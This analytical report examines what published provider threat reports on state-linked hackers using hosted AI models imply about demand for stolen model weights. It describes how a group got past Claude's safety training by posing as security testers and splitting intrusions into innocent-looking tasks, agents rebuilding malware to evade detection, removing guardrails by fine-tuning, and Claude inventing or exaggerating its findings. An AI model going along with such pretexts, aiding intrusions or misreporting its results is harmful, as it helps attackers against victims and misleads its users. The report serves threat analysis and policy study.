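# What state hackers' use of commercial AI models implies about demand for stolen model weights

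## Hosted models, model weights and the meaning of demand

Since 2024, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have published reports on state-linked hackers who use the companies' commercial AI models to research targets, draft phishing emails and write code. A hacking group is state-linked if a company or government attributes it, with varying confidence, to a state's intelligence service or to a contractor or proxy working for one. This attribution doesn't prove that the state ordered the hacking. The groups in these reports mostly use the models as ordinary customers do, by sending requests over the internet to a model that runs on the company's computers.

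A state could instead try to break into the company and copy the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that lets its holder run the model without the company. Whether the misuse reports are evidence of how much states want the weights depends on what a copy would give a state that an account does not.

### Weights and hosted access

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. The *Glossary* of NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, defines weights as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. Developers set them by training the model, which means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights as they go. Training one model can produce several sets of weights: those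 from the first long round of training, intermediate checkpoints, and fine-tuned versions that have had further training for a particular purpose.

RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, focused its study of AI security on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power and data used in training, and the developer's improvements in method. Reproducing the weights would require all of these, but someone who steals them needs only the computing power for inference (running the model after training) and the architecture, the layout of the network into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and sometimes possible to infer from them.

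Weights are also a discrete file, running to terabytes for the largest models, that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a developer's know-how, which is scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The paper notes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A thief who gets the file therefore has one finished model, but only part of the ability to build the next.

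Most people use AI models without ever having the weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API, a programming interface that lets other software send requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. In daily use, having stolen weights is much the same as having downloaded ones. Both differ from hosted access in five ways.

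| | Hosted model | Weights in the user's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompts | The provider, which can store and search them | Only the holder |
| Who can refuse or cut off use | The provider, through refusal training, filters and account bans | No outsider; the holder can train the refusals away |
| Who can modify the model | The provider; customers can adjust it only as far as the provider allows | The holder |
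| Who supplies the computing power | The provider, for a fee | The holder, who must own or rent the chips |
| Who receives upgrades | Customers, when the provider rolls them out | Nobody automatically; an open-weight user can download a later release, while a thief must steal again |

The first three rows favour the holder of the weights. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that API monitoring no longer matters to someone running the model independently, and that fine-tuning can remove the guardrails the developer trained in. Privacy may matter as much to an intelligence service as the lack of refusals, because every request to a hosted model gives a foreign company a record of what the service is working on.

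The last two rows favour the hosted customer, though the size of the advantage is debatable. Nevo called the computing needed to run a stolen model negligible. Tse and colleagues say that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so misuse at the frontier is mainly limited to well-resourced groups. These claims differ because Nevo was comparing the computing needed for a query with that needed to train the model, while Tse and colleagues were considering what a user needs before running the first query.

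Upgrades matter because a stolen copy stays the same while the developer keeps improving its own models. Rodriguez asked whether that limits the value of a theft, and Nevo answered that it depends on the purpose. In an economic race between countries, a copy loses value as better models appear, although it might still put the thief years ahead of where it would have been without the theft. A copy good enough to do something terrible remains just as dangerous when a better model appears elsewhere a few months later.

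It is also possible to copy part of a model without taking the file. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains the other model on the answers. The technique is common and has legitimate uses. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) observes that distillation also lets someone try to copy selected abilities of a hosted model through an ordinary API account, without breaking into the developer's network. The result is a different model with its own weights and only some of the original's ability.

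### How providers find and report misuse

A provider can see what its users type, so it can investigate them, and the reports on state-linked hackers come from those investigations. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators learn of suspicious activity on its model, Claude, from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources. They review what the user did, work out who is behind it "where the evidence allows", and ban the accounts. Anthropic then uses the findings to improve its safeguards and shares some of them with governments, other companies and the public.

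Detection can start with software that scans the traffic, since there is too much for people to read. Anthropic (2025) described classifiers that check users' requests for signs of harm and check the model's replies before or after they are sent. The company sees its investigators as a way to catch what this standard detection misses, and they use tools that summarise large volumes of conversations and pick out patterns. Google (2025) started instead with groups that its threat analysts already tracked, and combined the analysts' own reading with analysis by language models to study how those groups used Gemini, Google's model. Starting with known groups turns up their routine requests as well as the alarming ones, but it cannot reveal a group that nobody is tracking.

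Linking a suspicious account to a particular group is harder than spotting the account. A request to debug a script or translate an email could come from anyone, so OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company looks at patterns of behaviour and gives little weight to isolated exchanges. In one well-supported case from the report, OpenAI banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups already described by two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity. The email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Details of the code the users were developing matched malware in the firms' reports, and the targets, which included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence.

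Other links are weaker, and the reports usually word them more cautiously. In the same report, OpenAI described Korean-language accounts whose habits, time zones and themes fitted what security firms know of North Korean hackers, but declined to attribute them itself. For another operation, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) relied on language, working hours and the use of VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The users posed as a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives each group an internal label and says its attribution of one is "consistent with public reporting" linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. This is a weaker claim than identifying the group as Midnight Blizzard.

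The strongest evidence links a user's prompts to events outside the model. Google watched one unidentified group use Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards saw the group send phishing messages to those same accounts. Providers often lack such evidence. OpenAI warned that its main evidence about a scam network was the scammers' own inputs, and that it could not verify the victims and earnings they described. An investigator who has only a state-linked group's prompts likewise cannot verify what the group describes in them.

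When a provider concludes that an account breaks its rules, it disables the account and may share technical details with the authorities and other companies. The people behind the account can still try again. OpenAI's 2025 report included an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption. Users can also switch products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so each company sees only the stages that use its own models.

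Only a selection of this reaches the public. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report, and that they are not typical misuse. It publishes them because it thinks it has a duty to disclose misuse of its services, and because other developers may recognise the same patterns on their own platforms. Cases chosen this way can't show how common any kind of misuse is. A few publications are broader. For example, Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts together, so it can report what share of them used AI for a given task.

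### When stealing weights pays

Demand for stolen weights is the extra value a state sees in holding a copy of a model, compared with the best access it already has. The comparison with existing access matters most in this definition, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a state already has access to AI worth Va to it, and is considering a theft. If the theft succeeds, which happens with probability p, the state can operate with the stolen copy, and its position is then worth Vw. If the theft fails, the state still has Va. Either way it has paid the cost of the attempt, C, and has run the risk of being caught, whose expected penalty is E. On average, then, trying leaves the state with p × Vw + (1 − p) × Va − C − E. Doing nothing leaves it with Va. Trying is better when

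p × (Vw − Va) > C + E

The expression in brackets is the demand. The other terms decide whether a state would act on it.

Vw covers whatever the state could do with the stolen copy, including work that a provider would refuse or notice. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, suggests that a state might remove the safeguards to use the model for surveillance or weapons development, or might want a model that its developer has not yet released. Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since a country such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. The cost of running the copy is subtracted from Vw because a state pays it only if the theft succeeds, and C covers only the attempt.

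E is the harm from being caught multiplied by the probability of being caught. Banerjee mentions diplomatic damage, and the possibility that developers would tighten their security so much after one theft that a state has only "one chance", though he suspects that in practice it would have many. Exposure also depends on what the thief does with the model. A developer can train a model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase and use the phrase to identify a stolen copy offered to the public, but it could not test a copy that a state kept on a closed network. The developer's defences, which RAND grades on a five-step scale, mainly affect p and C.

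Va needs the most care because it stands for the best a state can do on a given task with any of its alternatives. It may have hosted accounts under false names, open-weight models, models made by its own companies, or models distilled from foreign ones. RAND reasons similarly about defence, saying that the right level of security for a model depends partly on whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the same idea marginal risk, which counts only the danger that an open release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

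Better hosted access raises Va. If a hacking group can open accounts easily, gets few refusals and seldom loses an account to a ban, it already has most of what the model could do for it, and a stolen copy would add little. Stricter filters and faster bans lower Va, which raises demand for stolen weights unless the group can use another model instead. When a provider replaces its model with a better one, Va and Vw both rise, because the hosted service and the weights behind it become more useful. The gap between them may widen or narrow, depending on how much of the new ability the provider lets this kind of user reach.

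Wanting AI tools is therefore different from wanting weights. Two offices in the same intelligence service might have opposite needs. One might write phishing emails all day with a hosted model that rarely refuses requests. It would appear often in threat reports but have almost no use for stolen weights. The other might work on secrets that it would never type into a foreign company's website. It would have no account and appear in no reports, yet it might want the weights badly. A count of prompts or accounts gives information about Va, because it shows that hosted AI is worth something to its users, but it does not measure the gap.

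The absence of known thefts is just as hard to interpret. RAND counted at least one leak, and perhaps two, of models that were among the best of their day, but Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. The record would be the same if states saw little to gain from a copy, wanted one but judged the attempt too difficult or risky, or if one of them had stolen a copy and kept it secret.

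## State-linked hackers using hosted models for research, phishing and code

OpenAI began reporting publicly on misuse of its models on 14 February 2024, when it and Microsoft announced that they had shut down the accounts of five hacking groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft's security analysts were then tracking more than 300 groups, 160 of them working for states. They collected data on activity from servers and other infrastructure that known groups used, and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for the same users on its platform.

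### The five groups of February 2024

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) profiles the five groups and lists the other names security firms use for them. The companies saw the groups using the models for the following purposes.

| Group, with an overlapping name | State link, according to Microsoft | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (APT28, Fancy Bear) | Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service | Research into satellite communications and radar imaging; simple scripts |
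| Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; drafting phishing emails; understanding published software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm (Tortoiseshell) | Iran, with an assessed connection to the Revolutionary Guards | Phishing emails; code for websites and apps; advice on avoiding detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon (Aquatic Panda) | China | Research into companies and security tools; scripts; translation; likely phishing content |
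| Salmon Typhoon (APT4) | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and public figures; fixing code |

The hackers could have typed many of these requests into a search engine, and Microsoft made that comparison about Salmon Typhoon's questions. Other requests were more closely tied to hacking operations. Forest Blizzard's interest in satellites and radar may have been related to the war in Ukraine, and one of Crimson Sandstorm's phishing emails was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. The model refused when Salmon Typhoon asked for code that looked malicious.

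Neither company had seen a significant attack that used the models, or a particularly novel technique. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says that GPT-4, then the company's leading model, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of publicly available tools that don't use AI. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion in earlier tests with outside security experts. Both companies had a commercial reason to make the benefit sound small, but the requests they describe support their assessment. An intelligence service with its own programmers and translators saves some time by giving such work to a chatbot, but gains little else. For work like this, a stolen copy of GPT-4 would have been worth very little to any of the five groups. This judgement applies to the models of 2023 and early 2024 and can't be extended to much stronger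 ones.

### OpenAI's cases of October 2025

By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks of accounts, including some used for scams and propaganda rather than hacking. The best-documented hacking case was a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity calls UTA0388. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the users were targeting Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

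They used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, usually short, polite ones supposedly from an invented academic or conference organiser. They asked for changes of tone, regional vocabulary and references to particular institutions, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also used ChatGPT to write and repair malware and the software for controlling infected computers. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated at this work. For example, they could discuss the finer points of encrypting their malware's traffic, but still protected it with a single fixed key.

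OpenAI concluded that the users wanted "incremental efficiency", meaning fewer language mistakes and quicker fixes when code failed. It found no sign that ChatGPT had given them abilities beyond well-documented public techniques.

The same users also looked into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They wanted a model to read web pages, compile a list of targets and write something likely to interest each one. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or, if they did, which model they used. Its evidence also doesn't show why they considered DeepSeek. Price may have been a reason, or the risk that mass phishing would attract attention on an American platform. The users already had a hosted American model and were considering a Chinese one that anyone could get, so this plan did not depend on stolen weights.

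OpenAI found that the Korean-language accounts it declined to attribute to North Korea divided their work in a more orderly way. Each account seemed to have one technical task, such as setting up private network servers or adapting browser extensions, and many were active during the same short periods. The users also sought help with code for stealing saved passwords and with phishing emails about cryptocurrency. Their activity resembled a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, but if these users worked for that government, the block did not keep them out.

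In all the hacking cases in that report, the models refused plainly malicious requests. The users mostly asked for things with an innocent use and probably used the results for harm elsewhere. These refusals slow a capable hacker somewhat but block much less of the work than one might expect, so a stolen copy that never refused would also add less than it might seem.

### Gemini in Chinese, North Korean and Iranian operations

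Google has published the largest number of named state cases. Its November 2025 and February 2026 reports cover mostly the same kinds of work that OpenAI found, but they show more clearly how some groups made a hosted model part of their routine.

UNC795, a Chinese group, was one of the heaviest users. Google saw it return to Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop tools for its intrusions. Gemini refused requests that broke Google's rules, but the group kept using it for other work. UNC795 also tried to build an AI tool for auditing code. APT31, another Chinese group, used Gemini to analyse software vulnerabilities and plan tests of specific targets in the United States. APT41, also from China, sought help in August 2025 with code for a system that controls hacked machines, Google reported that November. A few months later, it asked Gemini to explain how various open-source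 tools worked.

Some hackers used Gemini to learn about systems they didn't know. Google described a suspected Chinese group that was comfortable with Windows but asked Gemini for help with cloud services and with Kubernetes, software that companies use to run many applications across a set of servers. The group had obtained temporary access keys to a victim's cloud account and needed to learn how to use them. A specialist colleague could have answered the same questions, so Gemini saved the group time and staffing, which may matter a lot to a small team.

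The North Korean groups mostly used Gemini to support deception and theft. UNC2970 poses as a corporate recruiter to approach its victims, and Google saw it researching defence and cybersecurity companies, their technical jobs and salaries. According to Google, UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency, asked where digital wallets store their data, tried to develop code to steal the currency, and had Gemini write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. UNC4899 worked on exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws, probably to target web browsers and network equipment.

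Iran's APT42, which often impersonates staff of well-known think tanks, used Gemini to write and translate messages, research Israeli defence, and invent personas suited to a target's biography. By February 2026, Google had also seen the group use Gemini to help develop malware. Its most ambitious project was a tool for searching sensitive personal data in plain language, which was supposed to link a phone number to its owner, trace someone's travel, or list people with something in common. To build it, the group had to give Gemini the structure of its data, so Google learned what kinds of records the group was working with.

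Another Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, also called MuddyWater, gave away far more when it pasted one of its own scripts into Gemini to get help with it. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the wider campaign. This is the clearest example in the misuse reports of how hosted access can harm a state-linked user. The group would have avoided this loss by using a model on its own computer, but an open-weight model good enough to explain a script would have protected it just as well as a stolen one.

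Google connected a few of these research requests to later operations. Temp.HEX, a Chinese group, used Gemini and other AI tools to gather information on specific people, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google did not see Temp.HEX target those same people, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign.

### Russia's use of an open-weight model

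Russian hackers are almost absent from Google's Gemini cases. In a February 2026 report, Google listed Russia among the countries whose groups had used AI, but none of the report's hacking cases involves a named Russian group using Gemini. The best Russian example, from Google's November 2025 report, involves another model. In June 2025, Google found that APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, was attacking targets in Ukraine with malware that queried a language model while it ran. The model supplied commands for collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents from it. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

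The model was a version of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. APT28 could have downloaded the weights freely and lawfully and run the model privately. Instead, the malware sent its requests to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, probably using stolen access credentials. This may have been easier, or the group may have wanted to avoid running a server that investigators could trace. One case can't establish a general preference, but it shows that holding the weights isn't always the more attractive option, even for a military intelligence unit.

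In May 2026 Google reported two more malware families that suspected Russian hackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained long stretches of harmless code, written by a language model, that made the malicious part harder to spot. The evidence is the code itself, which doesn't show which model was used or whether the hackers ran that model themselves.

### How Google's judgement changed

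In February 2026 Google wrote that it had not yet seen any state-backed hacking group or influence operation achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat. In November 2025 it had described malware that queries a language model while running as a new phase of misuse that went beyond productivity gains. However, it said that several state groups using Gemini were becoming more productive without gaining novel abilities.

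The cases from May 2026 fit that description less well. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts asking a language model to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thought this gave the group a stock of exploits that would be impractical to manage without AI. Each request was still for ordinary technical help, but a few clever answers would not have had the same effect as thousands of routine ones. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a network of relay devices, which probably hid where its attacks came from. Even so, Google said that hackers, like other users, most commonly used language models for research and troubleshooting.

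By November 2026, Google's latest update, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, described hackers who had moved from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several AI agents. The February judgement therefore records what Google had seen by the end of 2025 and is no longer its current view.

### Microsoft's reports on North Korea

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft*, published in March 2026, deals mainly with North Koreans who get remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities, send their wages home and sometimes misuse their access. Members of one such group, which Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet, used AI to read job advertisements, pick out the skills employers wanted, and write CVs to match. They used a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, they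 relied on AI to answer colleagues' emails and write enough code to keep their jobs.

Nearly all of these requests would be normal from a real employee. A provider's filters are unlikely to catch someone who wants help replying to an email, so Jasper Sleet would gain almost nothing from a copy of a model without safeguards. Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts connected with such fraudulent workers, which gives some idea of how many accounts such an operation can use up.

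Microsoft saw Coral Sleet, a related North Korean group, write and rewrite malware with AI coding tools, and use AI agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test its malware. The group also bypassed a model's safeguards to produce malicious code. Some of the evidence was in the malware itself, which contained emoji and chatty comments typical of AI-written code. Like the Russian decoy code, these traces show that a model helped but not which one. Sapphire Sleet, a third North Korean group in the report, used AI to research jobs and industries so it could invent convincing personas for approaching people about interviews and investments.

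In March 2026 Microsoft had not yet seen hackers use AI agents on a large scale, which it attributed to the agents' unreliability and the operational risk. It mostly saw hackers using AI to produce text, code or media, while people chose the targets and decided when to strike. *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), which Microsoft published a few weeks later and based partly on its annual security report for 2025, also found that a human was typically still involved.

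In the April post, Microsoft also gives one of the few figures on how much AI helps hackers. It says that phishing campaigns using AI get as many as 54% of recipients to click, compared with about 12% for more traditional campaigns. If that is right, the gain in phishing is more than "incremental". But the figure covers criminals as well as states, and attackers who use AI may also choose their victims more carefully, which could explain some of the difference. Many models that hackers can use without stealing anything can also write a persuasive email.

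### Recurring tasks, countries and providers

The tasks changed little between 2024 and 2026. Almost every report describes hackers using models to research people and organisations, write or translate deceptive messages, write and fix code, and study published software flaws. Microsoft's 2024 list also included help with moving around a network after breaking in, which later became more common. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), a news report on Google's findings of September 2026, describes a Chinese group called Basin Castle profiling its targets, translating phishing messages, writing malware and troubleshooting commands inside victims' networks. Most of these tasks resemble those in the 2024 disclosure.

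The same four countries also recur in these reports. China has the most named groups, with four in Google's report of February 2026, compared with one each from Iran and North Korea. These counts are only a rough guide to who uses AI most, because the companies publishing the reports are American and their analysts concentrate on governments hostile to the United States. A friendly country's intelligence service could be using the same models every day without appearing in a report.

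Several groups appear repeatedly despite losing their accounts. Google disabled APT42's accounts in the case it reported in November 2025. It described the group's use of Gemini again in February 2026 and named the group again in September, under the label Calanque Ion. Some of these descriptions may cover overlapping periods, but nothing in them suggests that a ban deters an established group from using hosted models for long.

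Nobody has published a figure for how many groups use more than one provider, and no company could calculate it from its own records. The clearest case is UNC5673, a Chinese group that overlaps with Temp.HEX and has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. Google found that the group was using software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and shares their cost. Another Chinese group, UNC6201, tried to automate opening paid accounts, which would let it replace any that a provider closed.

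Other examples of hackers using more than one model are less complete. The Chinese-language users whom OpenAI banned were considering DeepSeek, and Jasper Sleet combined text models with image and voice tools. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that users apparently from China had used, or tried to use, its models and those of another American developer, though for surveillance and propaganda rather than hacking. By that October OpenAI was reporting that it increasingly found operations using several models. The known cases are a minimum, because a provider usually learns of a second model only when a user mentions it or another company shares what it knows.

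A group with accounts at three companies loses only part of its access if one of them bans it, and if one model refuses a request, the group may just try another. The best access a state already has is therefore usually better than any single company's safeguards would suggest, and the state would weigh the theft of model weights against that access.

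## State-linked hackers using hosted models to run intrusions

Until 2025, state-linked hackers mostly asked a model for help and then did the hacking themselves. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude to do most of the hacking. A year later, the company described two more large operations, one Russian and one run by Chinese speakers. Google's 2026 reports describe similar developments in other groups, and the latest covers an attack that ran without human involvement.

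### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

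The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and choosing its next step until it finishes a task. The hackers built software that broke each intrusion into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude, which could work on many targets at once. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, which got them past its safety training for long enough to launch the campaign.

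Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People did the rest, mostly by approving what Claude proposed. The times in this table come from two of Anthropic's examples.

| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Picked the targets and set up the work |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems and looked for weak points | Very little |
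| Breaking in | Wrote and tested code to exploit a weakness, in one to four hours | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack, in two to ten minutes |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what they opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, in two to six hours | Approved what to take, in five to twenty minutes |
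| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | None |

The 80 to 90% figure is based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the busiest times Claude carried out several operations per second, far more than people could have directed individually. The figure measures only effort, and people still decided whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal, so they may have contributed more than 10 to 20% of what made the campaign work. The group benefited mainly by being able to run many intrusions at once with a small team, which needed only a few minutes to review several hours of Claude's work.

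Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The report doesn't say how much time the checking took, or how many intrusions failed because of Claude's errors rather than good defences.

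The group mostly used free, widely available security-testing tools and wrote little malware of its own. Its main technical work was building the software that connected these tools to Claude. Claude therefore gave the group a lot of extra labour, but the report describes no attack method that a skilled human team lacked. After the first intrusions, the group seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations, which suggests it was part of a larger organisation.

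SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news report on the case, says Anthropic attributes the operation to China with "high confidence". Anthropic describes the operation as well funded and professionally coordinated, but its report doesn't give the evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. The company also has a commercial interest in Claude looking capable, and it ends the report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But it openly reports Claude's errors and the small number of successes, which makes its account more credible.

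Anthropic took ten days to map the whole operation and banned accounts as it found them. Its defences stopped the campaign, but only after several intrusions had succeeded. Hosted access was therefore good enough for the group to get into some of its targets.

Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argued that AI's speed and scale are most useful to hackers who want to break into everything and care less about staying hidden. He expected Western governments to keep using slower, more careful methods. If he is right, the same model is worth more to some states than to others, even if they have equal access to it.

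### GTG-20006

The best-documented Russian case is in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 by a group Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and cautiously links to Midnight Blizzard. One operator spoke Russian, and the targets and methods were typical of Russian state espionage. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Microsoft had separately linked part of the same activity, an operation against hotel Wi-Fi, to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. This attribution is stronger than one based on prompts alone because two companies with different data point to the same group.

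Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, counting those that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. The targets included ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but some were in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia. The group was especially interested in military drones and the companies that supply parts for them.

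In one part of the operation, the group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days using Claude to work out the system's design, which revealed its parts and suppliers and details of an unannounced product. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a North African government technology authority.

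The group also targeted individuals. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and used this access to go after travellers connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. It took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also gained access to live video from people's cameras.

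The group used AI at every stage. Its automated workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and checked for victims who had fallen for them. Claude ran some of the commands inside victims' networks under the hackers' direction. The group also used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

The group also automated the maintenance of its malware. Security companies normally slow hackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which the hackers must then rewrite. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, change and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic concluded that capable hackers can now get past new detections faster than defenders can develop them, "at least in theory".

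People directed the intrusions, but otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the instructions that drove the workflows. Anthropic says humans still set the targets and reviewed the stolen material in most of the hacking operations in the September report. Anthropic gave a percentage for how much of its work GTG-1002 automated, but not for GTG-20006, so we can't tell which group automated more.

It is also hard to say how much the group would have stolen without AI. Midnight Blizzard was an experienced espionage group long before Claude existed, and could have carried out many of these thefts with more people or more time. Anthropic says the automation mainly made the group faster. Even so, the group, which is linked to Russian intelligence, was willing to analyse stolen drone technology on an American company's computers. Fear of exposure therefore doesn't keep all secret work off hosted models,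 although the group may have had other work that it never showed to Claude.

### GTG-10007

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 ran the third large operation. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. They targeted about fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance and manufacturing, as well as several government agencies.

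Anthropic says the group copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also says the group gained enough access to a retailer's systems to show that it could change them.

Most of the group's effort seems to have gone into a programme for finding new vulnerabilities. Its AI agents examined the software in security products and network equipment, suggested possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the products in the group's own lab. The main target was a widely used intrusion detection product, in which the agents found several previously unreported vulnerabilities, called zero-days because the software's maker has had no time to fix them. One workflow, which examined network equipment, produced more than a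 dozen possible zero-days in a single month. The group also tried to use exploits against the same kinds of equipment in several governments' networks.

Much of this continued while the operators were away. Claude agents divided large tasks among themselves, and saved targets, stolen credentials and instructions so they could resume later. Another 13 agents regularly collected public material, including documents from US military and government websites. Other parts of the system summarised this material in the style of intelligence reports.

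Anthropic describes this as a sustained espionage operation, and some of the evidence fits. The group scouted the networks of foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and the public material it collected matched the priorities of a state intelligence service. One member had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

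Other evidence makes the state link much less certain than for the other two groups. That member and another operator were undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan. The automated workflows had targets around the world, but Anthropic found that the group's hands-on intrusions only targeted victims in China, so the Southeast Asian citizens' records presumably came from the automated workflows. The education company and the retailer were probably Chinese, and a foreign intelligence service would have little use for either, though a domestic security service might.

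The students could have been working for a contractor that serves the state, collecting exploits to sell, or building experience to impress an employer. Anthropic names no agency or contractor behind the group. GTG-10007 is therefore weak evidence of what the Chinese state itself does with hosted models.

The case is better evidence of what hosted access makes possible. A group that included two undergraduates ran a continuous search for zero-days alongside intrusions, malware development and intelligence collection, which would have taken a team of specialists a few years earlier. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer treat an operation's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it. State-linked groups are also harder to count, because amateurs can increasingly look like a government service.

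### Google's findings on vulnerabilities and attack tools

In May 2026, Google reported that Chinese and North Korean groups were particularly interested in using AI to find vulnerabilities. North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of prompts about known flaws. Another group, UNC2814, asked Gemini to help find flaws in router software and in systems that businesses use to exchange files. Other hackers experimented with a Claude add-on containing more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases from a Chinese website, intended to help the model analyse code like an expert.

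Google did not connect any specific zero-day in that report to these state-linked groups. The one it described in detail came from criminals, who planned to use it to attack many targets at once. It let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication on a popular tool for managing servers. Google had high confidence, based on the style of the code, that the criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit the flaw, but it did not think the model was Gemini. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

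A suspected Chinese group went further towards automating live operations. It used AI agents to look for and verify vulnerabilities at a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents could switch between tools and keep track of what they had found, with little supervision. Google doesn't say which model the group used or whether it broke into either target.

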